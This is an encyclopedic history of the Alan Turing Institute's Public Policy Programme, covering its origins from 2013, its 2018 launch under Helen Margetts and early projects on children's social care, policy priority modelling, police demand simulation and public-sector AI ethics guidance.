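# The Founding and Early History of the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme

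## How the programme came to be set up, 2013 to 2018

The Public Policy Programme was a research programme at the Alan Turing Institute (usually known as the Turing), the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It opened on 9 May 2018 to help government use these technologies to make policy and run public services. Data science uses statistics and computing to draw conclusions from large bodies of data, and government holds a lot of data, from tax records to benefit payments. Even so, the Turing had been open for three years before it had a programme for this work. The programme's first director was the political scientist Helen Margetts, who held the post until June 2025, according to Pearson in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*.

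### The Turing

The proposal for the Turing came from the Council for Science and Technology, a group that advises the prime minister. On 7 June 2013 its co-chairs, Mark Walport and Nancy Rothwell, wrote to David Cameron about the economic promise of algorithms. Five of the six recommendations in the Council for Science and Technology's *The Age of Algorithms* (2013) concern skills, from the recruitment of computing teachers to new master's degrees. In the sixth, the Council asked the government to create a national centre for research on algorithms and the application of data science, and suggested the name "Alan Turing Centre". (Later writers have miscounted. New Electronics' *A different approach to Big Data* gives eight recommendations, and the government's own case study, *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026), gives twelve.)

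Advising government was a modest part of this plan. The Council for Science and Technology listed six functions for the centre, including giving policy makers technically informed advice on the wider implications of algorithms and attracting senior people from business and public service for training. But the Council made its case for the centre under the heading of closer ties between research and business, and the main benefit it sought was economic return.

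The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, drew up a plan and a budget bid, and in 2014 the government announced £42 million for the institute. ITPro's *Big data investments* reported at the time that the money was to last five years and that the government would invite bids to host the institute. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) created the Turing in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), its main public funder. The Turing added AI to its remit in 2017. According to the Turing's own account on The Conversation, eight more universities joined in 2018: Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London, Birmingham, Exeter, Bristol and Southampton.

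More than 1,000 people took part in an exercise to decide what the Turing should study, which produced 100 proposals. The full research programme began only in October 2016. Around that time, New Electronics listed four strategic partners: the chip maker Intel, the bank HSBC, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, and the intelligence agency GCHQ jointly with the Ministry of Defence. The government partners on the list worked on defence and security, and none was responsible for schools, welfare or housing.

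### The summit of March 2016

Margetts was already involved with the Turing as director of the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of Oxford University that studies the internet and society. In the University of Oxford's undated interview *From 'disaster' to digital*, she recalled leading Oxford's bid for membership with two colleagues from mathematics and computer science. Her department was the only social science department among the Turing's partners.

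On 14 March 2016 she and Tom Melham, an Oxford computer scientist, convened a one-day Summit on Data Science for Government and Policy Making, with money from EPSRC. The aim was to learn how government could make better use of big data and of the Turing, and the academics were to do most of the listening. The Government Office for Science had prepared the way with a series of roundtables in Whitehall. The published account of the day, Margetts (2016), in *Alan Turing Institute and OII*, names four main speakers:

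- Mark Walport, co-signatory of the 2013 letter, who spoke as Government Chief Scientific Adviser
- Patrick Wolfe, deputy director of the Turing
- John Pullinger, the National Statistician and head of the Office for National Statistics
- Paul Maltby, director of data at the Government Digital Service

Staff from frontline departments also described algorithms that already made predictions in their daily operations. Others at the summit placed themselves in the "foothills" of data science, and much of the discussion was about what held them back. Delegates worried about skills. Government had previously outsourced its information technology, and they wanted departments to build their own data science capability this time, without confining it to a separate profession of specialists. Old systems were another obstacle, since a large department could be running thousands of databases that did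 not work together. Delegates complained repeatedly about the difficulty of sharing data between departments. The law sometimes limited what officials could share, but in other cases they did not know what they were allowed to do.

Much of the day was spent on ethics. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against reducing ethics to compliance with rules, since ethical problems seldom have a single right answer. Delegates favoured a national Council for Data Ethics, convened by the Turing, which a parliamentary committee had recommended in its report *The big data dilemma*. Delegates also learned at the summit that the Turing would have a working group on the ethics of data science.

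Margetts and Melham also argued that government was a special case because it taxes the whole population, gives away money on a vast scale and holds the legitimate use of force. No company does these things, so some of government's data and research problems exist nowhere else. They said that British government had led the way with computers in the 1950s and 1960s but had struggled to keep up ever since, and they hoped the Turing could prevent the same thing from happening with data science.

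### The Policy Innovation Unit

By the end of May 2016 the Turing was designing what Margetts and Melham called a Policy Innovation Unit, to work with departments on "data science for public good". They listed ten activities it could take on. The table compares these with what the Turing launched two years later, as described in the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, *OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018). Details missing from the announcement come from a later slide presentation by the programme's deputy director, Dorobantu, *Rethink government with data science and AI* (2022), and an interview she gave to the trade publication UKAuthority.

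| Proposed for the unit, 2016 | Counterpart in the programme, 2018 onwards |
|---|---|
| Secondments to the Turing for government data scientists | None announced |
| Short projects in departments for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers | Partial: five PhD places co-funded with the Office for National Statistics, with no mention of placements in departments |
| Accreditation of the Turing as a facility for public data | None announced |
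| Pilot policy projects using government data | Close: more than 25 research projects within about two years, though some, such as a study of hate speech on Twitter, used other data |
| Policy symposia on particular issues | None announced |
| A place for the Turing at regular meetings of senior officials | Partial: advice to one department on a new ethics body, but no standing seat |
| A link between the public and private sectors | None announced |
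| A trusted space, with time, for framing policy questions and working on them | Close: staff met hundreds of policymakers to ask which questions they could not answer |
| Exchange of expertise between departments | Absent from the announcement, but an aim by the time of the UKAuthority interview |
| Reviews of how a department or agency uses data science | None announced |

Half of the ten activities have no counterpart in the press release. This is weak evidence that they never happened, since the Turing could have taken secondees without announcing it. Still, the unit would have been largely a service to Whitehall, moving people, data and advice between departments and the Turing, whereas the programme that opened in 2018 was a research programme with an academic director. Its aims also included ethics, which was not among the ten activities, perhaps because the separate working group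 was to deal with it.

The accredited data facility looks like the most serious omission, because people at the summit had complained so often about sharing data. Several years into the programme, Dorobantu told UKAuthority that getting the data for a project was "still a problematic area". An accredited facility might have helped, but it could not have removed the legal limits some officials had described.

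It is unclear whether the programme grew out of the unit. Margetts was behind both, and the historical argument for the unit carried over almost unchanged. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2018 announcement opened with government's early adoption of large computer systems in the 1960s and gave the programme the task of restoring that lead. But neither the announcement nor Margetts's account in the University of Oxford interview mentions the unit. In the interview, she recalled proposing a public policy programme to the Turing's director because all the attention for big data had until then gone to the private sector. She gave no date or name, and could have meant either Andrew Blake, director from 2015, or Alan Wilson, chief executive from 2016. Her proposal may have been the unit under a new name, or a new project after the unit had lapsed. No document connects the unit to the programme,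 but the first possibility seems somewhat more likely because so much of the reasoning carried over.

### Data ethics and wicked problems

Work on ethics moved faster. The Turing held a workshop to decide what its research on data ethics should cover, and in November 2016 Floridi and his colleague Mariarosaria Taddeo published a paper that came out of it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *What is data ethics?* (2016) explains that they divided the field into three parts. The ethics of data deals with how people generate, record and share data. The ethics of algorithms covers how AI and other systems interpret data, and the ethics of practices covers professional codes and responsible innovation.

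On 17 January 2017 the Turing named the members of its Data Ethics Group. *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group* (Floridi, 2017) lists Floridi as chair and five other members: Jonathan Cave, Jennifer Davis, Phyllis Illari, Charles Raab and Burkhard Schafer. They came from all five founding universities, and their fields included law, economics, philosophy and politics. The group was to drive the Turing's research agenda in data ethics and advise the rest of the institute on good practice. It was probably the working group promised at the summit, though Floridi did not say so.

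Official interest was growing too. Pullinger returned to the Turing in December 2016 to give a public lecture, and in the ONS's *John’s Turing Lecture* (2016) he recalled urging people who work with data to "step forward into the policy space". Dorobantu counted 15 announcements on the government's website that mentioned data science or AI in 2015, 38 in 2016, 126 in 2017 and 271 in 2018. This measure is crude and probably reflects fashion as well as substance, but it suggests why a proposal for a policy programme would have been better received in 2018 than in 2016.

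Inside the Turing, Wilson also supported the case for public policy. He was a professor of urban and regional systems at University College London and one of four outside specialists whom the Council for Science and Technology had thanked for advice on its 2013 letter. In October 2017 he told Lila Randall of Research Professional News how the Turing might use data on "wicked" problems. The term usually means a long-standing policy problem with no agreed definition or final solution, but Wilson used it for problems that governments everywhere had known about for decades and, despite strenuous efforts, had not solved. His examples were housing for everyone, work for an ageing population and traffic congestion.

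The difference affects what a data science institute can promise. If these problems remain unsolved because good tools were lacking, better data and models may solve them. If people disagree about what would count as a solution, such as whether housing policy should favour owners or renters, a model can show the consequences of each option but cannot decide between them. Wilson's definition allows for both kinds of problem.

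By early 2018 the Turing's plans included public policy, but with little content. In *Introducing The Alan Turing Institute*, a talk to staff at the University of Exeter, Wilson set out eight challenges for the institute, the eighth of which was to "foster government innovation". The healthcare challenge already had projects with the British Heart Foundation and the Cystic Fibrosis Trust. Under government innovation, Wilson showed a computer model of Britain's road, rail, bus and ferry networks, and mentioned the National Infrastructure Commission and the future of cities. The Turing could by then draw on 145 Turing Fellows, academics employed by partner universities who also do research through the institute.

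### The launch and its director

The announcement on 9 May 2018 brought these strands together. It repeated the phrase about fostering government innovation and Wilson's language of "wicked" policy problems, and added ethical foundations for the use of data in policy-making. The Oxford Internet Institute presented the programme as building on work that was already under way:

- With its Data Ethics Group, the Turing was advising the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government body.
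- It was a founding partner of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, was to launch later in the year.
- It was working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on explaining decisions made with AI.
- It was paying half the cost, or some other share, of five PhD places with the Office for National Statistics.

Delegates in 2016 had wanted a national council convened by the Turing. Two years later there were instead two new bodies in the field, one belonging to government and one to a charity. The Turing was an adviser to the first and a partner in the second. Public concern had also grown, and the Nuffield Foundation cited the recent debate over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its alleged use of Facebook data. Wilson welcomed the programme as a commitment to policy and regulation that are "effective, ethical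 and equitable". He stepped down as the Turing's chief executive that September after two years in the post, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Sir Alan Wilson appointed Executive Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*.

Unusually for a political scientist, Margetts had once built computer systems for a living. After a mathematics degree she worked as a programmer and systems analyst for Rank Xerox and the oil company Amoco, as OxCAIGG's *Professor Helen Margetts OBE* records. In 1989 she left to study politics at the London School of Economics (LSE), where, she told the University of Oxford, nobody on her courses mentioned computers. She wrote her master's dissertation on the Operational Strategy, a disastrous 1980s project to computerise social security, and then a doctorate on government computing in Britain and America. During her doctoral research, the head of a Treasury division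 told her that it had no expertise for approving an outsourcing contract that was ultimately worth about £2 billion.

From 1999 she and the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy led three studies of government on the internet for the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. By 2018 she had spent nearly three decades studying the failure that she and Melham had warned against at the summit, in which departments buy technology they do not understand. She had also directed the Oxford Internet Institute from October 2011 to April 2018, according to the institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*. Her term ended weeks before the programme opened.

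Accounts differ on whether Margetts founded the programme alone. The LSE's *Professor Helen Margetts OBE FBA* names only her as founder, and the launch announcement includes no other appointment. UKAuthority calls Dorobantu a co-founder and says the two set up the programme in 2018. Within a month of the launch, they published *Digital power needs an ethical perspective* (Margetts and Dorobantu, 2018), which listed Margetts as programme director and Dorobantu as policy fellow. By October 2019 Dorobantu was deputy director, according to Trendall (2019) in Civil Service World. The two accounts are compatible if founding the programme includes both proposing it and building it. Margetts says the proposal was hers, and nothing contradicts her. Dorobantu's claim to be a co-founder rests on her work building the programme, and in the University of Oxford interview Margetts moved from "I set up"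 to "we founded" within one sentence.

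## What the programme said it was for

At the launch, the Turing gave the programme three aims: to explore how data-driven public services and policy innovation might solve long-running "wicked" problems, to develop ethical foundations for using data in policy-making, and to restore government's role as a leader in technology. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, Margetts said policy-makers could use data science and AI to improve services, design more effective policies and measure the results more accurately. She also warned that the technologies could be "technically daunting" for government and would bring new moral dilemmas and bias.

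The third aim was the vaguest. The announcement cited government's "critical investment in the iPhone and the internet" and its early use of large computer systems as evidence that it had once led. These are different kinds of leadership, because a government can pay for research that companies turn into products and still run its own computers badly. The aim also dropped out of later descriptions. *Ethics review of machine learning in children's social care* (Leslie, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) gave only the first two aims, as did the Highgate Literary and Scientific Institution's notice for a talk by Margetts during the pandemic.

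### The four challenges

After the launch, staff asked policy-makers which questions kept them up at night, why they could not answer them, and what data and expertise they had. Dorobantu explained in her slides that the programme drew four areas of work from these meetings. It came to call them its challenges:

- Use data science and AI to inform policy-making. This is about deciding what government should do, such as how much to spend on health when the money will also affect schools and jobs. The version on Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *The Turing Public Policy Programme at Leeds* adds "track impact", which means checking afterwards whether a policy worked.
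- Improve the provision of public services. Here government has already chosen the policy and needs to deliver it well, for example by sending inspectors where they are most likely to find problems.
- Build ethical foundations for the use of data science and AI in policy-making. This covers how government should behave when it uses the technologies itself, including whether it should use them at all.
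- Contribute to policy that governs the use of data science and AI. This covers the rules that government makes for everyone, including private companies.

The last two overlap. The Turing was already writing guidance with the data protection regulator on explaining automated decisions, and that guidance is as relevant to a council as to a bank.

The meetings probably did little to change the programme's direction. The first three challenges repeat what the Turing had said at the launch, and it was already advising government on the fourth. The list was also broad enough to fit almost any request from a department, so it was little help in choosing between them. It did last, though, and *The Alan Turing Institute Projects, Teams & Resources* (Sharan, 2021) listed the same four challenges.

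### Tasks for the technology

In April 2019 Margetts and Dorobantu published a comment in *Nature*, "Rethink government with AI". *Rethinking AI for Good Governance* (Margetts, 2022) cites the comment for the claim that AI has helped governments with three tasks: detection, prediction and simulation. Dorobantu's slides, which include figures from autumn 2019, add personalisation and "ethics and governance". *AI for policy* (Dorobantu and Margetts, 2021) explains all five.

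Measurement and detection mean finding out what is happening now. Official statistics can take months or years to compile, but machine learning can sort through large amounts of data as they arrive. In machine learning, a program picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. A regulator could train such a program on posts people have labelled as hateful, then use it to estimate how much hate speech is on a website.

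Prediction means estimating what is likely to happen next, such as how many pupils will need places at a new school. It can also concern single cases, and the founders gave the examples of a restaurant likely to fail a food safety inspection and a water pipe likely to crack. Both are fairly harmless, because a wrong prediction sends an inspector on a wasted visit, but wrong predictions about individual people can do more harm.

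Simulation lets policy-makers try out a policy before they adopt it. The founders were especially interested in agent computing, in which a program represents each person, firm or vehicle separately and gives it rules of behaviour. Dorobantu used the example of traffic, where the old method estimates density from the population, the roads and the state of the economy. An agent model instead simulates every vehicle, and jams form as they would on a road. A planner can then close a street in the model and see what happens. Margetts points out that field experiments, the alternative, are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. She also concedes that the early agent models performed very badly on real data, and quotes researchers who think copies of whole societies are still a long way off.

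Personalisation means fitting a service to the person who receives it, as Netflix does when it recommends films. A hospital might adjust a treatment plan to each patient. Personalisation was the least developed of the tasks, and Dorobantu's slides showed only private companies using it.

Ethics and governance mainly sets limits on the other four tasks. Dorobantu's example was the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017. The system produced 35 matches, of which 30 were clearly wrong. Police stopped five people, only one of whom was on the wanted list. The list was out of date, and that person was no longer wanted. But the founders also thought the technologies could help with fairness. Margetts told Trendall that data on sentencing or hiring can expose previously hidden bias, which government might then be able to correct.

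### The argument for academic help

The founders' case for a programme like theirs begins with the data government holds. Margetts told Trendall that government has "massive resources of transactional data", meaning the records that build up as it deals with citizens. No company has the tax records of a whole population, but government records are not always fit for analysis. Margetts notes that bureaucracies traditionally kept information in files, where officials could look up a single case but not study thousands together, and that many government computer systems inherited the problem. In the first wave of Covid-19, British data on deaths arrived several weeks late. For some tasks government does not have the data, since social media companies hold the posts needed to study hate speech.

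It is also not obvious that wicked problems are short of data. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that policies on social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false. They wrote that a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. By this standard, a wicked problem has no definitive answer for better data to reveal, though the looser definition Wilson gave Randall allowed for one.

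Dorobantu stressed a different difficulty. She told UKAuthority that policies affect one another, so health spending also affects education and the labour market, but departments plan separately and people are bad at following the connections. This is a good reason to build models, and it may explain why some problems have lasted so long, but models do not remove disagreement about goals. One of the programme's models, for example, helps developing countries prioritise policies to meet the United Nations' development goals, but governments have to supply the targets. Dorobantu's slides list how governments choose them, including through political deals, social pressure and copying successful countries. The programme could reasonably offer to help with wicked problems, but the launch statement's hope of solving them was too ambitious.

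The next step in the argument is Margetts and Melham's point from 2016 that government once led in computing and then fell behind. Margetts traces the lead to 1943, when the Post Office built the world's first digital programmable computer, which codebreakers later used at Bletchley Park. She blames part of the decline on very large outsourcing contracts, through which governments lost their own experts. She cites the *Nature* comment for the result, which is that governments have generally been slower than companies to adopt data-intensive technologies. Leslie and colleagues cite it for the same point about local and national authorities in the UK.

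The history mostly supports this, although a wartime codebreaking machine is poor evidence about civilian departments, and Margetts says security and defence agencies still tend to be the most advanced. The gap may also have been closing. An American study she cites found that 45% of the federal agencies it examined had experimented with AI by 2020, and that agencies had built over half of the applications themselves. But experimenting shows only limited progress, and British departments may have been further behind.

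Dorobantu then gave four reasons why governments would struggle with AI as they had with earlier systems. They lacked in-house experts, could not match private salaries and found it hard to evaluate contractors' work, and past IT disasters had made their staff wary. On 30 October 2019 she counted the people on LinkedIn who described themselves as data scientists in 13 departments. She found 162, of whom 98 worked in three departments (Education, Work and Pensions, and Justice). The Department of Health and Social Care had one. The count missed anyone without a LinkedIn profile and left out the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics, so the true total was surely higher. Dorobantu presented the count as a sign that departments were building up expertise, which is also a fair reading.

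The difficulty with contractors is perhaps her most convincing reason. In 2020 critics faulted the American border agency because it could not explain the failure rates of its scanning technology, which a supplier owned. Her point about salaries is a weaker argument for academic help, because universities compete with the same companies for staff.

Dorobantu concluded from all this that independent academics have a duty to help. But government could instead pay its specialists more, train more of them or write better contracts, and free outside help might make these reforms seem less urgent. The founders did not want departments to depend on them. Margetts argues that AI is badly suited to outsourcing, because governments lose control of key features, and that governments should develop their own capacity. Dorobantu told UKAuthority that the Turing was not like a consultancy, which might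 build the same system for 20 departments. Her researchers wanted to build something and move on, so the plan for departments was to "train them up and hand it off to them".

This answer is convincing about motives, since academics gain little from keeping a department dependent on them. But academics who want to move on may leave too soon. Margetts complained to Trendall that in earlier research on hate speech, people would build a tool, write a paper and then "chuck it over the wall". A handover also requires staff in the department who can maintain the model. The Department for Education, which had 37 data scientists by Dorobantu's count, could probably have done this, but a department with only one could not, and by the founders' own argument such a department needed the most help.

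### Children at risk

Councils in England have a legal duty to protect children in their area. According to Leslie and colleagues, the number of investigations into possible serious harm rose by 151% between 2006–07 and 2016–17, and austerity limited the money available. Dorobantu told Trendall that councils without enough social workers were increasingly looking to machine learning to identify children at risk. She said they could write such an algorithm, but the more important question was whether they should. Budget cuts were the reason these councils were interested, but she thought it a mistake to use AI to save money, because people who want savings will not invest enough to make it work.

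The idea has some merit. Social workers can give too much weight to vivid details and be slow to change their minds about a family, and statistical risk assessments in the United States have sometimes been more accurate than social workers' judgment. *Machine learning in children's social care* (Dorobantu, 2022) listed greater consistency between cases and between social workers as an advantage.

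What Works for Children's Social Care, an organisation that collects evidence on such services, asked the programme and Oxford's Rees Centre to review whether using machine learning in this field was ethical. The Department for Education paid for the review. The researchers read the literature, held a roundtable with 31 people and ran a workshop with 10 family members who had experience of social care. They did not test a model themselves.

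Their main worry was the data. Councils mostly deal with poor families, so their records contain a lot about them and little about rich families. A model trained on these records will tend to rate poor children as higher risks and overlook children in danger in wealthier homes. If social workers act on its scores, their new investigations add to the records used to train the next model. Training a model only on the cases that social workers chose to investigate leaves another gap, because nobody knows what happened to the other children. A model can also become wrong when the service improves. In American data, a parent's own time in foster care predicts abuse or neglect, but this link should weaken if foster care gets better.

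The records also leave out what families do well. One council told the roundtable that its social workers had asked that a risk tool also show families' strengths. Leslie and colleagues feared that scores could damage the relationship between social workers and families, and they doubted that councils had the staff, skills and resources to use such systems responsibly.

Even an apparently accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 children are at serious risk, and that a model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 90 children who are at risk and 990 who are not, so only one flag in 12 is correct. This proportion depends on how common abuse is in the general population, and according to the review, nobody has good figures for that.

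Leslie and colleagues made eight recommendations, including a national requirement for responsible design, the consent and involvement of families, and the use of data to study why families need help. They did not call for a ban. Margetts similarly distinguishes between forecasting how many children will need care, which helps a council to plan, and scoring each child. She says that a score of 65% is highly ambiguous for an individual, and that the best-known system, in Pittsburgh, relied on far richer records than councils usually have.

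Dorobantu was blunter, telling UKAuthority that she was "nowhere near convinced" that the right data or tools existed, and that, unlike some private companies, she would not dare to tell councils the Turing could build them a system. She gave two of the review's reasons, that minorities are over-represented in the data and that the data do not show what is good about a child's home. Before a council relied on a model, somebody would have to demonstrate that it did better than social workers. A defender of the algorithms could argue that social workers are biased too, and that refusing to build a model leaves every decision to them, but this is only a reason to think a model might do better.

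What Works later looked for that evidence, and Community Care reported the result under the headline *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. Michael Sanders, What Works' executive director, said the onus was now on anyone who claimed that the technique worked. Councils remained free to try it. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) guides them from identifying a problem to retiring the tool, with an ethics check before the design stage, but it is not statutory.

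## The first team and its first projects

By about the end of 2019, the programme had set up more than 25 projects, including the review of machine learning in children's social care. The programme's own staff was very small for this amount of work because academics elsewhere did most of the research.

### The staff

Margetts was the director, and Dorobantu became her deputy. They later shared the directorship, and Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) thanked them as co-directors in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*.

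David Leslie worked on ethics. The date he joined is uncertain. *Project explAIn* (2019), a joint report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, lists him as an Ethics Fellow who chaired a discussion in March 2019. By June he had also finished a long guide to AI ethics, so he had probably started some months before March. According to the Institute, he later became its Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research.

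Dorobantu told audiences that the programme had hired a team of seven to oversee its activities. Her slides list seven fields, possibly one for each person: political science, economics, finance, philosophy and ethics, law, public policy, and international relations. Pauline Kinniburgh was on the team, and Leslie was presumably the philosopher. It is unclear whether the seven included Margetts and Dorobantu.

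The list does not include computer science or statistics, although most of the projects needed them. The team could manage without them because its job was to link government to the Turing's researchers. In September 2019 those researchers included more than 400 Turing Fellows, over 70 researchers based at the Turing and over 25 research engineers.

### From a question to a project

A typical project began in three steps:

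1. A public body brought the team a question it could not answer.
2. The team asked about the body's data and expertise, as it had in its first meetings with policy-makers, and also how the work would affect society, what ethical problems it raised and whether the Turing was able to help.
3. If so, the team found researchers, mostly at universities, and oversaw the project.

From the outset, some of the questions were about ethics, and Dorobantu told Trendall that many organisations were not equipped to deal with them. In a council, the person who ran the IT system usually had to decide whether to use an algorithm.

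The third step depended on the Turing's partner universities. Leeds joined in 2018, and the university's *Turing Fellow* records that 24 of its researchers then received fellowships. One was Daniel Birks, who began a two-year fellowship on 1 October 2018 and soon led projects on policing for the programme.

By about the turn of 2020, 70 public bodies had asked the programme for help, according to Dorobantu's slides:

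| Type of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Government departments | 13 |
| Non-ministerial departments, including five regulators | 8 |
| Agencies and other public bodies, including three regulators | 26 |
| "High profile groups" | 6 |
| Local authorities | 9 |
| Police forces | 8 |

More than 65 researchers from 10 universities were working on the 25 or so projects. Dorobantu estimated that they had done tens of thousands of hours of work for the public sector. A total of 20,000 hours would average about 300 per researcher, or eight weeks of full-time work, so many were probably part-time.

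These figures show that public bodies wanted help, but not how many of the 70 received it or did anything differently afterwards. Demand was also uneven. Nine local authorities is few when England alone has more than 300, and according to Dorobantu, councils were among the bodies least able to answer such questions themselves.

UKAuthority reported that the public policy team had about 50 researchers. The article is undated, but it mentions the pilot of the AI Standards Hub, which puts it in about 2022. This count is separate from the seven people who oversaw the early projects and the 65 academics who carried them out. By 2022 the programme apparently had many more researchers of its own. Dorobantu said this gave it enough spare capacity to respond fairly quickly to requests and to do some projects for free.

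### Policy Priority Inference

The first of the programme's four challenges was to inform policy-making. Its most ambitious early project in this area, Policy Priority Inference (PPI), was for governments abroad. PPI is a computer model of how a government divides its money between development goals. Omar Guerrero, of University College London and the Turing, developed it with Gonzalo Castañeda, an economist at a research centre in Mexico City. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) sponsored the work.

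Many governments do not publish what they spend on each goal, so the model estimates this spending from development indicators, which are statistics on matters such as health, crime and pollution. In *Policy priority inference*, Guerrero and Castañeda (2020) applied the model to 141 indicators for Mexico from 2006 to 2016. They put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning better outcomes.

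The simulation has one agent for the central government and one for each official in charge of a policy. In every round, the government agent divides up its money by a fixed rule. It favours issues that are far from their goals, and gives less to officials it has caught wasting money. For each issue, G is the gap between the indicator and its goal, and H is the official's record of detected waste, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The issue's claim on the budget is

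q = G^(1 + H)

and its share of the money is q divided by the total of all the claims. With a gap of 0.5 and a clean record, the claim is 0.5. With the worst record it is 0.5 squared, or 0.25, so the official loses half the claim.

Each official then spends part of the money on the policy and wastes or diverts the rest. Officials gain from a rising indicator and from the money they divert, minus a penalty if the government notices. An official who diverted more last time and did better from it will divert more again. The chance of detection depends on how well the country monitors spending and on how wasteful the official is compared with the others, so waste is harder to detect where all officials are wasteful.

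Finally, some of the indicators rise, which is more likely if more money reaches the policy or if progress on another issue helps. A separate growth factor for each indicator represents everything the model leaves out, including firms, households and foreign organisations. Guerrero and Castañeda adjusted these factors until all the simulated indicators reached their real 2016 values at the same time. They ran the simulation many times and took each issue's average share of the money as its inferred priority, which gives a ranking of the issues rather than amounts in pesos.

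By this method, Mexico's highest priority had been building statistical capacity and its lowest had been fighting organised crime. Guerrero and Castañeda thought both results fitted what observers said, since earlier governments had invested in public data and violence had soared. The second comparison is not very convincing, because violence can rise even when a government is trying hard to stop it, and Mexico had sent its army against the drug cartels in December 2006. However, the model measures only extra money relative to past spending, so the low ranking for fighting organised crime does not strictly contradict the army's deployment.

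A more general problem is that the model will tend to rank the issues that improved most as priorities, even if they improved for other reasons. Guerrero and Castañeda did not know what goals past governments had set, so they used the values the indicators reached in 2016. The gap at the start of the simulation is therefore the progress Mexico went on to make, and the simulated government favours large gaps. Because they could also adjust a growth factor for every indicator, quite different priorities could probably have produced the same final values. Guerrero and Castañeda got similar results with other formulas for dividing the money, but those formulas all followed the same logic. Guerrero answered in The Living Library's *Policy Priority Inference* that matching the indicators was only one of several ways they checked the model.

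The model is easier to defend as a planning tool, because a government can then supply its real goals. Mexico's development plan for 2019–2024 had 234 objectives, 67 of them with concrete indicators. Guerrero and Castañeda used these to estimate how long the goals would take to reach and which issues would speed up progress on others. They called the Mexican application "an early proof of concept", and said it was not an evaluation of past governments.

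UNDP announced in *Supercharging sustainable development with a new Policy Priority Tool from the Turing* (2020) that it had deployed the tool in two Latin American countries, but gave no example of a budget that had changed as a result. UNDP later used the tool in Colombia and reported in *How likely are we to achieve the SDGs at the current pace* (2024) that it had strengthened the evidence available there. In 2020, Guerrero hoped that spending data would take the technology "to a whole new level". But Guerrero and Castañeda warned in *Government Expenditure and Sustainable Development Prioritization* (2023) that spending categories usually do not match the indicators and that the data often cover only a few years.

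### Police demand in Leeds

The second challenge was to improve public services, where the Leeds researchers had a more modest aim. Police forces need to plan for changes in demand, but the effect of a rise in one type of crime depends on how many officers are on shift and what else they are doing. *Forecasting the future of Policing*, by Coleman, Birks and Heppenstall, describes two linked models of this problem that they built with collaborators at University College London.

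The first model generates an artificial year of crime. It uses past records to build a Poisson distribution for each type of crime in each area. This is a standard formula for the probability that an event will happen a given number of times when only its average rate is known. If an area averages two burglaries a day, for example, the formula gives a 14% chance of a day with none and a 5% chance of a day with five or more. The model draws a number of crimes from the distribution for every day of the year.

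The second model simulates the police. Each officer is a separate agent who comes on and off shift and receives crimes from the first model as they occur. Simple rules set how many officers a crime needs and for how long. A planner could add burglaries, for example, and see whether the officers fall behind.

The first model predicted crime rates for Leeds as a whole to within 10% of the real ones. This result is modest, because a city's total is much easier to predict than the number of crimes in one neighbourhood on one day. The model also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is a weakness in a tool for planning for change, and people still have to decide which changes to test. Crime is only part of police work, and Coleman and colleagues planned to add other kinds of demand in a larger project.

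They released the crime model as free software and described the police model as a proof of concept. The Leeds Institute for Data Analytics lists a second project under Birks, on what drives demand for policing and whether simulation could help forces plan for it. This appears to be the project *Exploring Agent Computing for Understanding Police Demand*, which the University of Leeds dates from 25 February to 24 August 2019. Coleman and colleagues wrote that such simulations could become the basis for planning tools, but they did not report that any force was using theirs. The Alan Turing Institute's online list of the programme's impacts does not include the models.

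### The guide to AI ethics

The programme had much more influence on official guidance, which was part of its third challenge, on ethical foundations. Between November 2018 and April 2019, the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence reviewed how the public sector could use AI. They found that teams building AI systems needed more specific guidance. On 10 June 2019 they published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*. In its foreword, three ministers said the government had worked with the Turing on the guidance about ethics and safety.

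Leslie wrote this part. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, addressed the people in charge of departments and projects, and meant the guide to supplement the government's existing Data Ethics Framework. It has three layers:

- Four values, which are to respect, connect, care and protect. Leslie drew them from medical ethics and human rights, and a team uses them to decide whether a project is ethically permissible at all.
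- Four principles, which are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. These are more practical. Fairness, for instance, covers the data, the design of the model, its outcomes and how staff put it to use.
- A "process-based governance framework", which turns the values and principles into procedures for each stage of a project, so that the team can later justify what it did.

The second layer is useful because a system can pass one test and fail another. For example, a model that scores children's risk might have sound data and still be unfair in use if social workers trusted its scores for some families and ignored them for others.

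Leslie told teams to match their procedures to the risk, since a spam filter raises fewer problems than a system that detects cancer. He advised them to use standard, interpretable techniques where possible, and gave separate advice on "black box" systems, whose workings are hard to follow. He left each team to judge its own risks. This is practical because the team knows the project best, but a team keen to finish has a reason to judge the risks low.

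The UK Government gave the guide official standing but shortened it. In the government's print version, which has the same title as the online collection, the chapter on ethics is a summary, and readers are supposed to consult Leslie's full text when they apply it. The University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019) called his work the most comprehensive guidance on the subject to date, and Dorobantu's slides described it as the most comprehensive in the world. Because the full text is so comprehensive, however, busy officials may read only the summary.

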